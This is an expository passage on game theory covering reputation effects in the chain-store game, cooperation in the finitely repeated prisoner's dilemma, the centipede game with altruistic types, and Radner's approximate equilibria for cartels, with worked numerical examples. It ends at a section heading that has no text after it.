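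Bayes' rule gives a simpler explanation of why the doubt can be so small. A competitor that enters must think the chance of a fight is no more than b. If the store then fights, its reputation is divided by that chance, so with b = 0.5 it at least doubles. A reputation that starts at one in a thousand can double at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. A store that fights every entrant therefore faces only a few entries, however many towns there are. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) states that if the store may be committed to fighting, then in every sequential equilibrium competitors stay out until a final stretch of the game whose length does not depend on the total number of rounds. As the number of towns grows, the store's average profit per town approaches a, the maximum possible.

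In the original game, deterrence was already a Nash equilibrium, though subgame perfection excluded it. Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which the store and the competitor choose at the same moment, and fighting is worse for an ordinary store whatever the competitor does. If everyone knows that the store is ordinary, the only Nash equilibrium is entry and acceptance in every town. With a small doubt, competitors again stay out until near the end. This result matters for the prisoner's dilemma, where Nash equilibrium alone rules out cooperation.

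### The beliefs that the result requires

Kreps and Wilson do not claim that theirs is the only sequential equilibrium. Suppose there are two towns, b is 0.5, and the store is strong with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, the first competitor enters and either type of store accepts it. The second competitor then stays out. If the store had fought, the second competitor would have lowered its estimate of the probability that the store is strong to 1/4 and entered. Even a strong store therefore prefers to accept the first competitor, giving up 1 to gain a in the next town.

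Treating a fight as a sign of weakness is strange, but Bayes' rule allows it here because neither type fights in the first town in this equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring *plausible* beliefs. Under this requirement, changing some of the store's past acceptances to fights, with the rest of the history unchanged, must not lower its reputation. They prove that all sequential equilibria with plausible beliefs lead to the same play, unless δ exactly equals one of the cut-offs.

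The condition seems mild, and I would expect few readers to object to it.

Sequential equilibrium leaves some freedom about what competitors believe after events that should not happen, such as a fight by a store that has already accepted an entrant. Kreps and Wilson assume that competitors still treat the store as ordinary after such a fight. Selten found this kind of unshakeable certainty hard to believe, but the equilibrium does not depend on it. Play would be the same if the fight restored just enough reputation to make the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

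### Stores that follow a rule

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion by giving competitors a different kind of doubt about the store. In their model, a store that weighs costs and benefits would rather share a single market than fight over it. But competitors see a small chance that the store fights every entrant as a matter of routine, and another small chance that it always shares. They might suspect, for example, that a committee runs the firm and does not maximize anything consistently, or that the firm has found a way to commit itself in advance.

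Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish *payoff types*, which have unusual preferences, from *commitment types*, which simply follow a rule. They add that one can describe a simple rule as a preference if following it is best in the whole repeated game and not just in a single round. The strong store of Kreps and Wilson does not meet that condition, because it prefers fighting in any one town but would accept a competitor if doing so kept later ones away, as happens in the two-town example. A store that fights by rule would never do this, and Milgrom and Roberts obtain a unique sequential equilibrium without separately requiring plausible beliefs.

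Nobody has to randomize in their equilibrium. Ordinary stores differ in how much a fight costs them, and only the store knows its own cost. It fights if that cost is below a limit, which falls as fewer markets remain. A fight therefore shows competitors that the store's cost is below the current limit or that it fights by rule. Competitors also differ, and some have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they expect a fight. Price wars can therefore occur early, which is impossible in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium.

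Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many entries a store would face if it fought every one. Suppose that a fight leaves a competitor with 0, unopposed entry brings it 1, and staying out is always worth at least 0.75. A competitor will then enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one in four. If the chance that the store fights by rule is about one in a thousand, at most four competitors enter. The limit is nine at one in a million and fourteen at one in a billion, regardless of the number of markets.

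They were arguing against the view, common among economists, that price wars against newcomers are irrational and therefore rare. They mention government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, though they concede that it is hard to know whether the lines meant to deter others. Their model also predicts few price wars, but because the threat usually works. With so few to observe, the model is difficult to test with market data.

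### When every competitor knows the store's payoffs

Deterrence can survive even if no competitor has any doubt about the store, as long as the store is unsure what the competitors know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two competitors and three equally likely situations. In situation A, the store automatically fights. In situations B and C, it is an ordinary store that loses 0.2 if it fights, gets 0 if it shares the market, and gets 1 if the competitor stays out. Each competitor gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the store shares, and 0 if it enters and the store fights.

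The first competitor always knows whether the situation is A, B or C. The second can recognize C but cannot tell A from B. The store knows whether it is in A but cannot tell B from C, so it doesn't know whether the second competitor has recognized it as ordinary.

Suppose that the actual situation is C, and the first competitor enters. If the store shares, the second competitor will enter too, and the store gets nothing from either market. If the store fights, it loses 0.2, but as far as it knows, there is an even chance that the situation is B. If it is B, the second competitor would still consider A and B equally likely after a fight, and would stay out because entering would bring it only 0.5 on average. The store therefore expects to gain −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 by fighting. The first competitor foresees the fight and stays out.

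In C, both competitors know that the store is ordinary, and this is common knowledge between the store and the first competitor. The induction still fails because the store doesn't know what the second competitor knows. Kreps and Wilson, who credit Milgrom with the point, conclude that Selten's argument needs the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, which they consider a very strong assumption for any real situation.

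### Doubt on both sides

So far only the store has had a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which the store faces the same competitor in every round, and that competitor may be strong too, meaning it profits from entering even if the store fights. An ordinary competitor now has a reason to keep entering, because the store might take it for a strong one and give way.

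The result is a *war of attrition*, in which each side takes losses to continue and hopes that the other will give up first. Giving in reveals that a player is ordinary. If the store gives in first, the competitor enters unopposed for the rest of the game. If the competitor gives in first, it stays out until near the end. At each moment, an ordinary player on either side gives in with low probability, so both sides' reputations for toughness rise for as long as the fight lasts.

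Kreps and Wilson solve a continuous-time version of the game. If the store's reputation, meaning the probability that it is strong, is p, the two sides are evenly matched when the competitor's reputation is pᶜ, where c = b/[a(1 − b)]. With Selten's payoffs, c is 2/3, so a store with a reputation of 0.1 is evenly matched against a competitor with a reputation of about 0.22. If the competitor's reputation is also 0.1, the competitor backs down at the start with a probability of about 0.54. If it enters instead, its reputation jumps to 0.22 and the war begins. From then on, an ordinary player on either side expects no net gain, because the expected cost of fighting cancels the expected gain from winning.

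Such a war requires both sides to have a lasting stake in the game. When the store meets a series of identical competitors who each play only once, the first competitor has little reason to bluff for the benefit of the others, so if it is ordinary, it nearly always stays out.

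## A small chance of a cooperative opponent: the prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game

Just as a little doubt lets a store profit from a reputation for fierceness, it can let a player in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma profit from a reputation for returning cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proved this in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. When both players are known to be rational, no Nash equilibrium of this game allows cooperation, whereas the chain-store game has Nash equilibria in which the store's threat to fight deters entry.

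The four economists call the players Row and Column. With prior probability δ, Row is a behavioural type who can only play tit-for-tat, which means he cooperates in the first round and then copies Column's previous move. Otherwise he is rational and has the usual payoffs. Row knows his own type, but Column knows only δ. Column is certainly rational, and Row knows this.

### Two rounds by hand

In the running example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If the game lasts two rounds, Column will defect in round 2 whatever happened in round 1, because no later round depends on her choice. A rational Row therefore gains nothing later by cooperating in round 1, so he defects in both rounds.

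Column's first move is less obvious. Cooperating in round 1 lowers her payoff in that round by 1, whatever Row does. If Row is rational, she gains nothing in round 2 in return. If he plays tit-for-tat, he will cooperate in round 2, and she can then defect and get 3 instead of 0. Cooperating first therefore raises her round 2 payoff by 3δ on average, so she does it if δ is at least 1/3.

In a longer game, a chance smaller than one in three is enough. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a simple example of why. Suppose that Row either defects in every round or plays a trigger strategy, cooperating until Column defects and then defecting for good. Column can cooperate until either Row defects or the last round arrives, and then defect. If Row always defects, she loses 1 in the first round and gets 0 after that. If Row plays the trigger strategy, she gets 2 in every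 round but the last, and 3 in the last. If she instead always defects, she gets 3 in the first round against the trigger strategy and 0 otherwise.

With the running payoffs and N rounds, trying cooperation is better than always defecting if the chance of the trigger strategy is above 1/(2N − 1). This threshold is 1/3 for two rounds, 1/19 for ten and 1/199 for a hundred. It falls because the gain from a successful attempt grows with the length of the game, while the loss from a failed one stays the same. Rasmusen's example has 10,001 rounds, a 1% chance of the trigger strategy and somewhat larger payoffs. Column expects about 495 from trying cooperation and 0.1 from always defecting.

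A rational Row would not defect in every round against such a Column, because he would earn far more by cooperating until near the end and then defecting just before she does. This makes cooperation safer for her than the example assumes, which is why a small doubt has such a large effect. Column need not believe that Row is really a tit-for-tat player since, as Rasmusen observes, she doesn't care whether he is pretending as long as he keeps it up.

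### An exact solution when Row moves second

The full equilibrium is easier to find if Column moves first in each round and Row sees her move before choosing his own. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) analysed this version in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Here the tit-for-tat type copies the move Column has just made, and the game has a single sequential equilibrium except at borderline priors.

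With the running payoffs, the calculation is much like the one for the chain store. In the last round, a rational Row defects. If Column cooperates, she gets 2 from a tit-for-tat player and −1 from a rational one, so she cooperates only if Row's reputation, the probability she gives to his being the tit-for-tat type, is at least 1/3. In any earlier round, too, she cooperates if the chance that he will cooperate in response is above 1/3.

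Suppose that Row's reputation is below 1/3 in the round before the last. Like an ordinary store with a weak reputation, a rational Row then randomizes in equilibrium. He cooperates just often enough for cooperation to raise his reputation to exactly 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance that he cooperates is then three times his current reputation. Column needs this chance to be at least 1/3, so a reputation of 1/9 is enough. One round earlier, 1/27 is enough, and with n rounds left the cut-off is (1/3)ⁿ.

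If δ is 0.1 and the game lasts a hundred rounds, both players cooperate with certainty in the first 97. In round 98, Column still cooperates with certainty, and Row cooperates with an overall probability of 0.9. If he cooperates, his reputation rises to 1/9, which makes Column indifferent in round 99. From then on, she cooperates with probability 1/3 as long as he has not defected. Once either player defects, neither cooperates again.

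The cut-off depends on how much Column risks. In the ten-round games that Cox and colleagues study, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0. Column risks 4 to gain 3, so she needs a reputation of 4/7 in the last round. The same rule gives a cut-off of about 0.004 in the first round.

An extra round can help less when both players move at once. With three rounds, Column still needs a prior of at least 1/3 that Row plays tit-for-tat to cooperate in round 1, because she could instead defect, see whether Row cooperates, and win back a tit-for-tat player by cooperating in round 2. With four rounds, the prior she needs falls to 1/9.

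### Why Row imitates tit-for-tat

The four economists found the last rounds of the simultaneous game too complicated to solve in full. They instead proved a limit, which holds in every sequential equilibrium, on the number of rounds in which either player defects.

For the proof, we halve the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The lone defector gets *t* and the lone cooperator gets *s*, so *t* = 1.5 and *s* = −0.5 in the running example. In general, *t* must be above 1, *s* below 0, and *t* + *s* below 2. The last condition ensures that the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Let *p* be Row's reputation and *n* the number of rounds left.

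The proof begins with the case where Row reveals that he is rational. A tit-for-tat player never defects right after Column has cooperated, so if Row does so, it becomes common knowledge that he is rational. The usual backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and both players defect in all of them and get 0.

Row also reveals that he is not a tit-for-tat player if he cooperates right after Column has defected. Doing so would lower his payoff in that round and gain him nothing later, so he defects. He therefore has a decision to make only in the first round and after Column has cooperated, when he can either cooperate, as a tit-for-tat player would, or defect and reveal that he is not one.

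The next step is to work out the least that Column can expect. Suppose she has just cooperated, and plans to go on until Row defects and then to defect for good. Against a tit-for-tat player, she gets 1 in each of the n rounds. Against a rational Row, the worst that can happen is that she gets s once. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

pn + s.

If she has just defected, Row will certainly defect in the current round. She can restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat player by cooperating anyway and accepting s. She then has n − 1 rounds left, so she can expect at least

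p(n − 1) + 2s.

This second, lower figure also leads to a minimum for a rational Row. Suppose he simply plays tit-for-tat to the end. Column does at least as well against him as she would if he followed his equilibrium strategy, so she still gets at least the minimum. Row cannot fall far behind her, because tit-for-tat never lets her exploit him twice without exploiting her in between. The largest possible gap is t − s, the difference between the two payoffs in a round where only she defects. Subtracting this from her minimum gives him at least

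p(n − 1) + 3s − t.

Now suppose that Column has just cooperated and Row is deciding what to do. If he defects, he gets at most t in this round and nothing afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at least s in this round, and the minimum just calculated applies to the remaining n − 1 rounds. His reputation does not fall, because he has done what a tit-for-tat player would do. Cooperating therefore brings him at least p(n − 2) + 4s − t. This is more than t if

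n > (2t − 4s + 2p)/p.

Row's reputation, p, starts at δ. While more than (2t − 4s + 2δ)/δ rounds remain, a rational Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Column learns nothing from watching him and p stays at δ.

In the running example, the threshold is 5/δ + 2, which is 52 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 502 for δ = 0.01. So if Column thinks there is a 1% chance that Row plays tit-for-tat, a rational Row will imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 498 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

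### How much cooperation the proof guarantees

A tit-for-tat player defects whenever Column has just defected, so Row's imitation does not by itself ensure cooperation. But as long as Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, each defection lowers Column's total payoff. If she defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gets t and then s, instead of the 2 she would get from steady cooperation. If she waits longer before returning, she loses about 1 for every round in which she defects. Too many defections would leave her worse off than if she had cooperated until Row stopped.

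This limits the number of times she can defect in equilibrium, and Row answers each defection with only one of his own. In the running example with δ = 0.1, the formulas in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* imply that at most 166 rounds contain a defection by either player, however long the game. The theorem is informative only when the game is long compared with this limit. In Rasmusen's illustration, where the limit is 2,500, the players might defect in every round of a 2,500-round game, but they must both cooperate in at least 7,500 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

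The theorem doesn't restrict when the defections happen, so it doesn't rule out a few by Column early in the game. The four economists rule out early defections only for equilibria that are not *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that no other sequential equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. If an equilibrium includes early defections, the players can do better in another one that leaves them out and continues as if they had happened. In the undominated equilibria, nobody defects while more than (2t − 4s + 2δ)/δ + 1 rounds remain. This threshold is 53 rounds in the running example with δ = 0.1.

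Steady cooperation until near the end therefore also requires assuming that the players do not settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for them. This may be reasonable for two people who both want to cooperate, but it does not follow from their rationality. The assumption is unnecessary in the version where Row moves second.

The four economists also say that their bounds are loose. If Row is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, with t = 1.5 and s = −1, the last formula allows defection in any of the final ten rounds, although Column would defect only in the last. The proof assumes the worst at each step, so the figure of 53 rounds does not predict when cooperation will end. With the same δ and payoffs, cooperation is certain to last until three rounds remain when Row moves second.

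The proof establishes that the limit depends on δ and the payoffs but not on N, so the players cooperate in nearly every round of a sufficiently long game. Rasmusen stresses how little doubt this takes. Tit-for-tat players can be rare, because rational players have good reason to imitate them. Assuming that most people are known to play tit-for-tat would leave little to explain, since cooperation would then be unsurprising.

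The choice of tit-for-tat matters more than how rare it is. Tit-for-tat rewards Column's cooperation and punishes her defection, so both players have something to lose. The four economists also tried a second model, with uncertainty about the payoffs of a single round. Cooperation is possible in that model but not guaranteed.

### Two rational players who know that they are rational

Even the small chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player can be absent from both players' minds. The four economists give an example with three possible states of the world:

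| State | Row is | Row cannot rule out | Column cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a tit-for-tat player | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | rational | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | rational | 2 and 3 | 3 |

Suppose the actual state is 3, which was by far the most likely from the start. Row is rational, and Column knows it. Row also knows that Column is rational, because she is rational in every state. But he cannot rule out state 2, in which she would think he might be a tit-for-tat player.

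Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her. Column is not deceived, but if she defected early, he would realize this and cooperation would end. She does better to act as if she believed him and keep collecting the payoff from mutual cooperation. The four economists state, without a detailed proof, that both players will again cooperate until near the end.

Adding one more layer of knowledge does not restore the induction. Suppose there is also a state 4, in which Row is again rational. Row can recognize this state, but Column cannot tell it apart from state 3. In state 4, Column knows that Row is rational, and Row knows that she knows. But Column isn't sure that he knows she knows. As far as she can tell, he may still be hoping to deceive her, so she keeps acting as if he had succeeded. Row knows she is pretending, and he keeps pretending too because he also benefits.

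Each further state added in the same way would give the players another layer of knowledge. Cooperation would remain possible in a long enough game if the number of layers was finite. This agrees with the earlier count, in which defection throughout a hundred-round game required ninety-nine layers. Two people could know a great deal about each other's rationality and still have far fewer layers than that.

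A later paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible, even if no player suspects another of playing tit-for-tat.

### A centipede game with a few altruists

In the centipede game, the helpful behavioural type can be simpler. To explain why people in their laboratory did not stop at once, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) proposed in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* that players see a small chance that their opponent is an altruist. In the version below, an altruist always passes, which lets the game continue.

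*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You*, a 1994 article in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the four-turn centipede game with two players named Rita and Bruce. Two pots of money start at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller one to the other player. If the player passes, both pots double and the other player gets a turn.

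| The game ends when | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rita takes at turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bruce takes at turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Rita takes at turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bruce takes at turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction tells Rita to take the 40 cents. Now suppose that each player is an altruist with probability δ, independently of the other, and is otherwise selfish. A selfish Bruce takes at turn 4, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. At turn 3, a selfish Rita can take $1.60. If she passes, she gets $6.40 from an altruistic Bruce and $0.80 from a selfish one. Let p be the probability she gives to his being an altruist. Passing is at least as good as taking if

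6.40p + 0.80(1 − p) ≥ 1.60,

which means that p is at least 1/7.

If δ is 1/7 or more, Rita will pass at turn 3 whether she is selfish or not. A selfish Bruce therefore passes at turn 2, expecting to take $3.20 at turn 4 instead of 80 cents now. Rita knows that he will pass, so she passes at turn 1.

With a smaller δ, such as 5%, the players have to consider what a pass reveals. At turn 2, a selfish Bruce is then in the position of a rational Row with a low reputation, and he too must choose at random. In equilibrium, he passes just often enough for a pass to raise Rita's belief that he is an altruist from 5% to 1/7. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance that he passes must then be 0.05 divided by 1/7, or 0.35. This belief makes Rita indifferent between taking and passing at turn 3, and she passes just often enough to make Bruce indifferent at turn 2. He gets 80 cents if he takes. If he passes,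 he gets $3.20 if Rita passes and 40 cents if she takes, so the overall chance that she passes must be 1/7.

| Turn | Player | Chance that a selfish player passes | Overall chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rita | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bruce | about 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Rita | about 0.10 | about 0.14 |
| 4 | Bruce | 0 | about 0.14 |

At turn 1, a selfish Rita can take 40 cents. If she passes, she has a 0.35 chance of reaching turn 3, where she can take $1.60, and otherwise gets 20 cents. Passing is worth 69 cents on average, so she passes. Most passes at turn 2 come from selfish players, since only 5% of players are altruists. A selfish Bruce passes because he hopes that Rita will mistake him for an altruist or that she is one herself.

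Rita will pass at turn 1 only if the chance that Bruce passes at turn 2 is at least 1/7. That chance is seven times δ, so she is certain to pass if δ is above 1/49, or about 2%. In a six-turn version with pots that keep doubling, a δ above 1/343 would be enough. Below the cut-off, a selfish Rita still passes sometimes, because otherwise Bruce would treat any pass as proof of altruism.

The cut-off falls quickly here because the pots double. In the dollar game from the first section, a player who continues loses $1 if the opponent then stops and gains only $1 if the opponent continues. A selfish player therefore needs an even chance that the opponent will continue, and the cut-off halves every two turns. In a six-turn dollar game, player 1 is certain to continue at turn 1 if at least one player in eight is an altruist. With twenty turns, about one in a thousand is enough.

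The NYU lecture notes *More On Extensive Form Games* prove the corresponding result for another centipede game whose payoffs rise by fixed amounts. If the game is long enough, both players always pass at first. In the final phase, they choose at random, and selfish players become less likely to pass as the end approaches.

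## Players who settle for nearly the best: Radner's approximate equilibria

In the reputation models, a few possible players always fight, reciprocate or pass, and everyone else still chooses the best strategy available. Two years before those models appeared, the economist Roy Radner proposed a different departure from perfect rationality in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). Radner's players are content with a strategy that comes close to the best. They have no doubts about one another's payoffs, and none of them follows a fixed rule.

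An *ε-equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If ε is 0, it is a Nash equilibrium. Radner usually measured the gain as an average per round.

John Nash had already suggested the idea in a comment on a 1950 experiment in which two people played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow*, quotes Nash's remark that trigger strategies were "very nearly at equilibrium". Against a trigger strategy, defecting in the last round would have gained one player half a cent and the other a cent. A hundred rounds of cooperation would have earned the first player 50 cents and the second a dollar.

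Economists also rely on approximate choice when they describe competitive markets. David Levine points out in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that even the smallest wheat trader could raise the price very slightly by holding back some wheat. The standard theory assumes that traders ignore such tiny gains.

### Cartels in a long-lived market

Radner's firms compete as Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. The firms would earn most by restricting output together, but each would then be tempted to produce more. If they repeat this game a known number of times and a single round has only one equilibrium, backward induction rules out a cartel in every round.

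Radner found that this changes if firms accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. When the market lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. When there are many firms compared with the market's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to perfect competition.

A simple market shows where both results come from. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the average output per firm. Using the average means the number of customers grows with the number of firms, as in the case Vienneau (2013) describes in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*. In a cartel, each firm produces 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. With n firms, one that cheats can gain up to (n − 1)²/(16n) in one round, or roughly n/16 when n is large. The gain grows with the number of firms because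 one firm's extra output then lowers the price less.

Suppose the firms keep to the cartel until somebody cheats, and then return to Cournot's equilibrium for good. Cheating is most profitable in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, but the gain is averaged over all N rounds. With ε = 0.01, ten firms can maintain the cartel throughout if the market lasts at least 51 rounds, while a hundred firms need at least 613. The firms could also agree to end the cartel at an earlier round, since cheating would gain them no more than it does in the last round.

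With a thousand firms and only ten rounds, a firm that cheats in the first round gains about 62 and gives up at most 2.25 in cartel profits over the other nine. No small ε would make it ignore such a gain. Any price well above the cost of production creates a similar temptation, so the price has to stay close to cost.

### The last round of the prisoner's dilemma

The same mechanism works in the prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs. Suppose both players use trigger strategies. Defecting in the last round brings 3 instead of 2. Defecting one round earlier also gains 1 but loses 2 in the last round, and defecting earlier still loses more. The best deviation therefore gains 1 in total, or 1/N per round. With ε = 0.05, both players can cooperate in every round, including the last, of any game with at least 20 rounds.

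Constant defection is still an ε-equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Radner's approach shows that cooperation is possible, whereas a small chance of a tit-for-tat player makes it unavoidable in a long enough game. Levine complains that approximate equilibrium in general makes too many predictions.

The result also depends on how players add up their payoffs. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) uses the same stage game but has players discount the future, so that each round counts β times as much as the one before. A gain of 1 in the last of N rounds is then worth β^(N − 1) at the start. With β = 0.99, this is below 0.05 only if the game has at least 300 rounds.

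The jump from 20 rounds to 300 comes mostly from how the loss is measured, not from impatience. In the first calculation, players accept a loss of 0.05 per round, which adds up to 1 over 20 rounds. In the second, they accept a loss of 0.05 over the whole game. If they discount at the same rate but measure the loss as a discounted average per round, 19 rounds are enough. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each round or to the whole game.

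### When the player judges the gain

Mailath and colleagues object that a gain can seem negligible at the start of a game and still be large when a player is able to take it. Defecting in round 300 of the 300-round game is worth slightly less than 0.05 when valued at the start, but 1 when the player reaches that round.

They distinguish two kinds of approximate equilibrium. Both require that, whatever has happened so far, no player could gain more than ε by switching to another strategy for the rest of the game. In an *ex ante* perfect ε-equilibrium, which is Radner's version, players value that gain as of the start of the game. In a *contemporaneous* perfect ε-equilibrium, they value it as of the moment they would switch.

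Trigger strategies pass the first test in the 300-round game but fail the second. If ε is below 1 and players do not randomize, constant defection is the only contemporaneous equilibrium. Cooperating in the last round lowers a player's payoff by 1, which is more than the ε they will accept, so cooperation unravels as usual, however long the game is.

The same timing matters in a relative of the centipede game that Mailath and colleagues describe. A prize grows at the rate at which two players discount the future, and in each period both decide simultaneously whether to take it. A lone taker gets half the prize and the other player gets nothing. If both take it, they split what is left after a cost of 1. If both plan to take the prize in the same later period, either could gain about 0.5 by taking it one period sooner. With β = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, they can wait 230 periods if they discount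 this gain back to the start, but if they value it when it arises, somebody takes the prize immediately.

Each version requires an awkward assumption about the players. In the ex ante version, a player counts on the opponent to follow a trigger strategy to the end, even though the opponent will eventually have a substantial reason to abandon it. Mailath and colleagues see two possible explanations. The player may fail to look ahead, which is odd for someone who can work out which strategies come within ε of the best. Or both players may commit to their strategies at the start, but then there seems little point in requiring good choices after every possible history.

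Players in the contemporaneous version look ahead, so it is unclear why they would settle for less than the best strategy, since the calculation that shows a strategy to be within ε of the best also reveals the best one. Mailath and colleagues consider whether natural selection or imitation might leave small mistakes uncorrected, but they expect both processes to respond to payoffs over the whole game, which would favour the ex ante version. Players might also miscalculate payoffs slightly, but that fits poorly with the assumption that they perform backward induction flawlessly.

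A better reason to use the contemporaneous version is that the payoffs on paper may be slightly wrong. Levine interprets ε as a measure of how far people's real preferences may differ from those in the model. Mailath and colleagues prove that any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ by at most ε/2 from those on paper is a contemporaneous ε-equilibrium of the game on paper. The converse also holds if players do not randomize. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the last round becomes a best choice only if the payoffs are off by at least half a unit, for example if mutual cooperation and lone defection are both actually worth 2.5. An error of 0.05 does not change the outcome, even in a very long game.

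Players could instead deter defection in the last round by posting bonds. Eswaran and Lewis (1983), in *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding*, suppose that each player deposits a bond at the start, which earns interest and is forfeited if that player defects. The bond must be worth 1 by the last round. If it earns interest at the rate players discount the future, a 300-round game with β = 0.99 requires a deposit of just under 0.05, the same sum that Radner's players ignore. Bonds allow the players to be exactly rational, but somebody has to hold the deposits and enforce the agreement.

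### Averaging over the rounds that remain

Radner also considered a version in which players judge a gain when it arises, but average it over the remaining rounds. With ε = 0.05, they must then defect in the last round, because defecting gains 1 and there is only one round to average it over. Cooperating would bring an average loss of 1/2 with two rounds left, 1/3 with three, and so on.

The induction continues back to the point where 19 rounds remain, when a player who cooperates loses slightly more than 0.05 per remaining round. With 20 rounds left, the average loss is exactly 0.05, which the players can accept. They must therefore defect for the last 19 rounds however long the game is, and in a hundred-round game they can cooperate for the first 81.

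Eswaran and Lewis prefer this version to averaging over the whole game, because a firm deciding what to do next should care only about profits it can still earn. It also doesn't rely on players ignoring a large gain in the last round. But it makes players' tolerance for losses depend oddly on how many rounds remain. A player will accept a total loss of up to 5 with 100 rounds left and up to 1 with 20 left, but will refuse a loss of 1 with 19 left.

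In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1996) raise the related objection that a loss may be small on average but large in total. They therefore define a *satisficing* equilibrium, in which the total loss over the rest of the game must not exceed a fixed amount. In the prisoner's dilemma without discounting, a limit below 1 rules out all cooperation, and a limit of 1 allows it in every round, however long the game is. They acknowledge that near the end of the game, a fixed total can be large compared with what players can still earn.

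In the centipede game, the effect of a fixed limit on the total loss depends on how the stakes grow. In the dollar version, the last player gives up $1 by continuing, however many turns there are. In Rita and Bruce's game, where the pots double at every turn, Bruce gives up $1.60 by passing at turn 4, and in a six-turn version he would give up $6.40 by passing at turn 6. Lengthening the doubling game therefore makes it harder for players who tolerate small losses to pass throughout, although it makes a small chance of meeting an altruist more effective at encouraging passing.

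### When a small sacrifice costs almost nothing

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so the smallest possible sacrifice in the last round is 1. But firms can usually adjust their output or prices by small amounts. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, showed that in such *smooth* games a very small ε can sustain full cooperation until very near the end. Even in the last few rounds, behaviour hardly depends on the size of ε.

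To see why, take the market described earlier with only two firms. In Cournot's equilibrium, each produces 2/3 and earns 2/9. Since 2/3 is each firm's best output given what the other produces, its profit curve is flat at that point, so a small change in its own output barely reduces its profit. But each firm gains noticeably when the other produces less, because the price rises.

Suppose that both firms cut output by x. Each then earns x/3 − x² more than in equilibrium and could gain at most a further 9x²/8 by cheating. If x is 0.01, each earns about 0.0032 more and could gain only about 0.0001 by cheating. Halving the cut roughly halves the benefit to each firm but reduces the possible gain from cheating to a quarter.

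In a repeated game, this small benefit in the last round can support much larger output cuts in earlier rounds. Suppose that neither firm discounts the future and that each tolerates a total loss, judged at the moment of choice, of 0.0001, or 0.04% of what it would earn in one round of a full cartel. In the last round, both firms can cut output by about 0.009 and each earn an extra 0.003. If either has cheated earlier, both return to Cournot's equilibrium and lose this extra profit. In the round before, the threat of that loss deters cheating that would gain up to about 0.003, so both firms can cut output by 0.053. One round earlier, they have more to lose by cheating, so they can cut output further.

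| Rounds left | Output per firm with no tolerance | Tolerance of 0.0001 | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.614 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.657 | 0.666 |

An output of 0.5 is the full cartel. Making the tolerance ε a hundred times smaller shortens the full cartel by only one round, which illustrates Conlon's point that behaviour depends little on ε.

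Benoît and Krishna give a general theorem for games in which players can vary their choices continuously and the equilibrium of the stage game is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for everyone. If the game is long and the players are patient, they can sustain cooperation under any positive limit on the total loss, however small.

They also show that exactly rational firms can achieve the same result if they have a penny to divide after the last round. The firms receive the penny only if they name the same division, so they can agree to punish a firm that cheated earlier with a smaller share. Real firms nearly always have some small matter left to settle, and no model includes every such matter.

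The objection about timing is therefore serious for the prisoner's dilemma but much weaker for the markets Radner studied. In a market, players can judge every gain when it arises, tolerate almost no loss, and still cooperate for nearly the whole game.

### Machines too small to count the rounds

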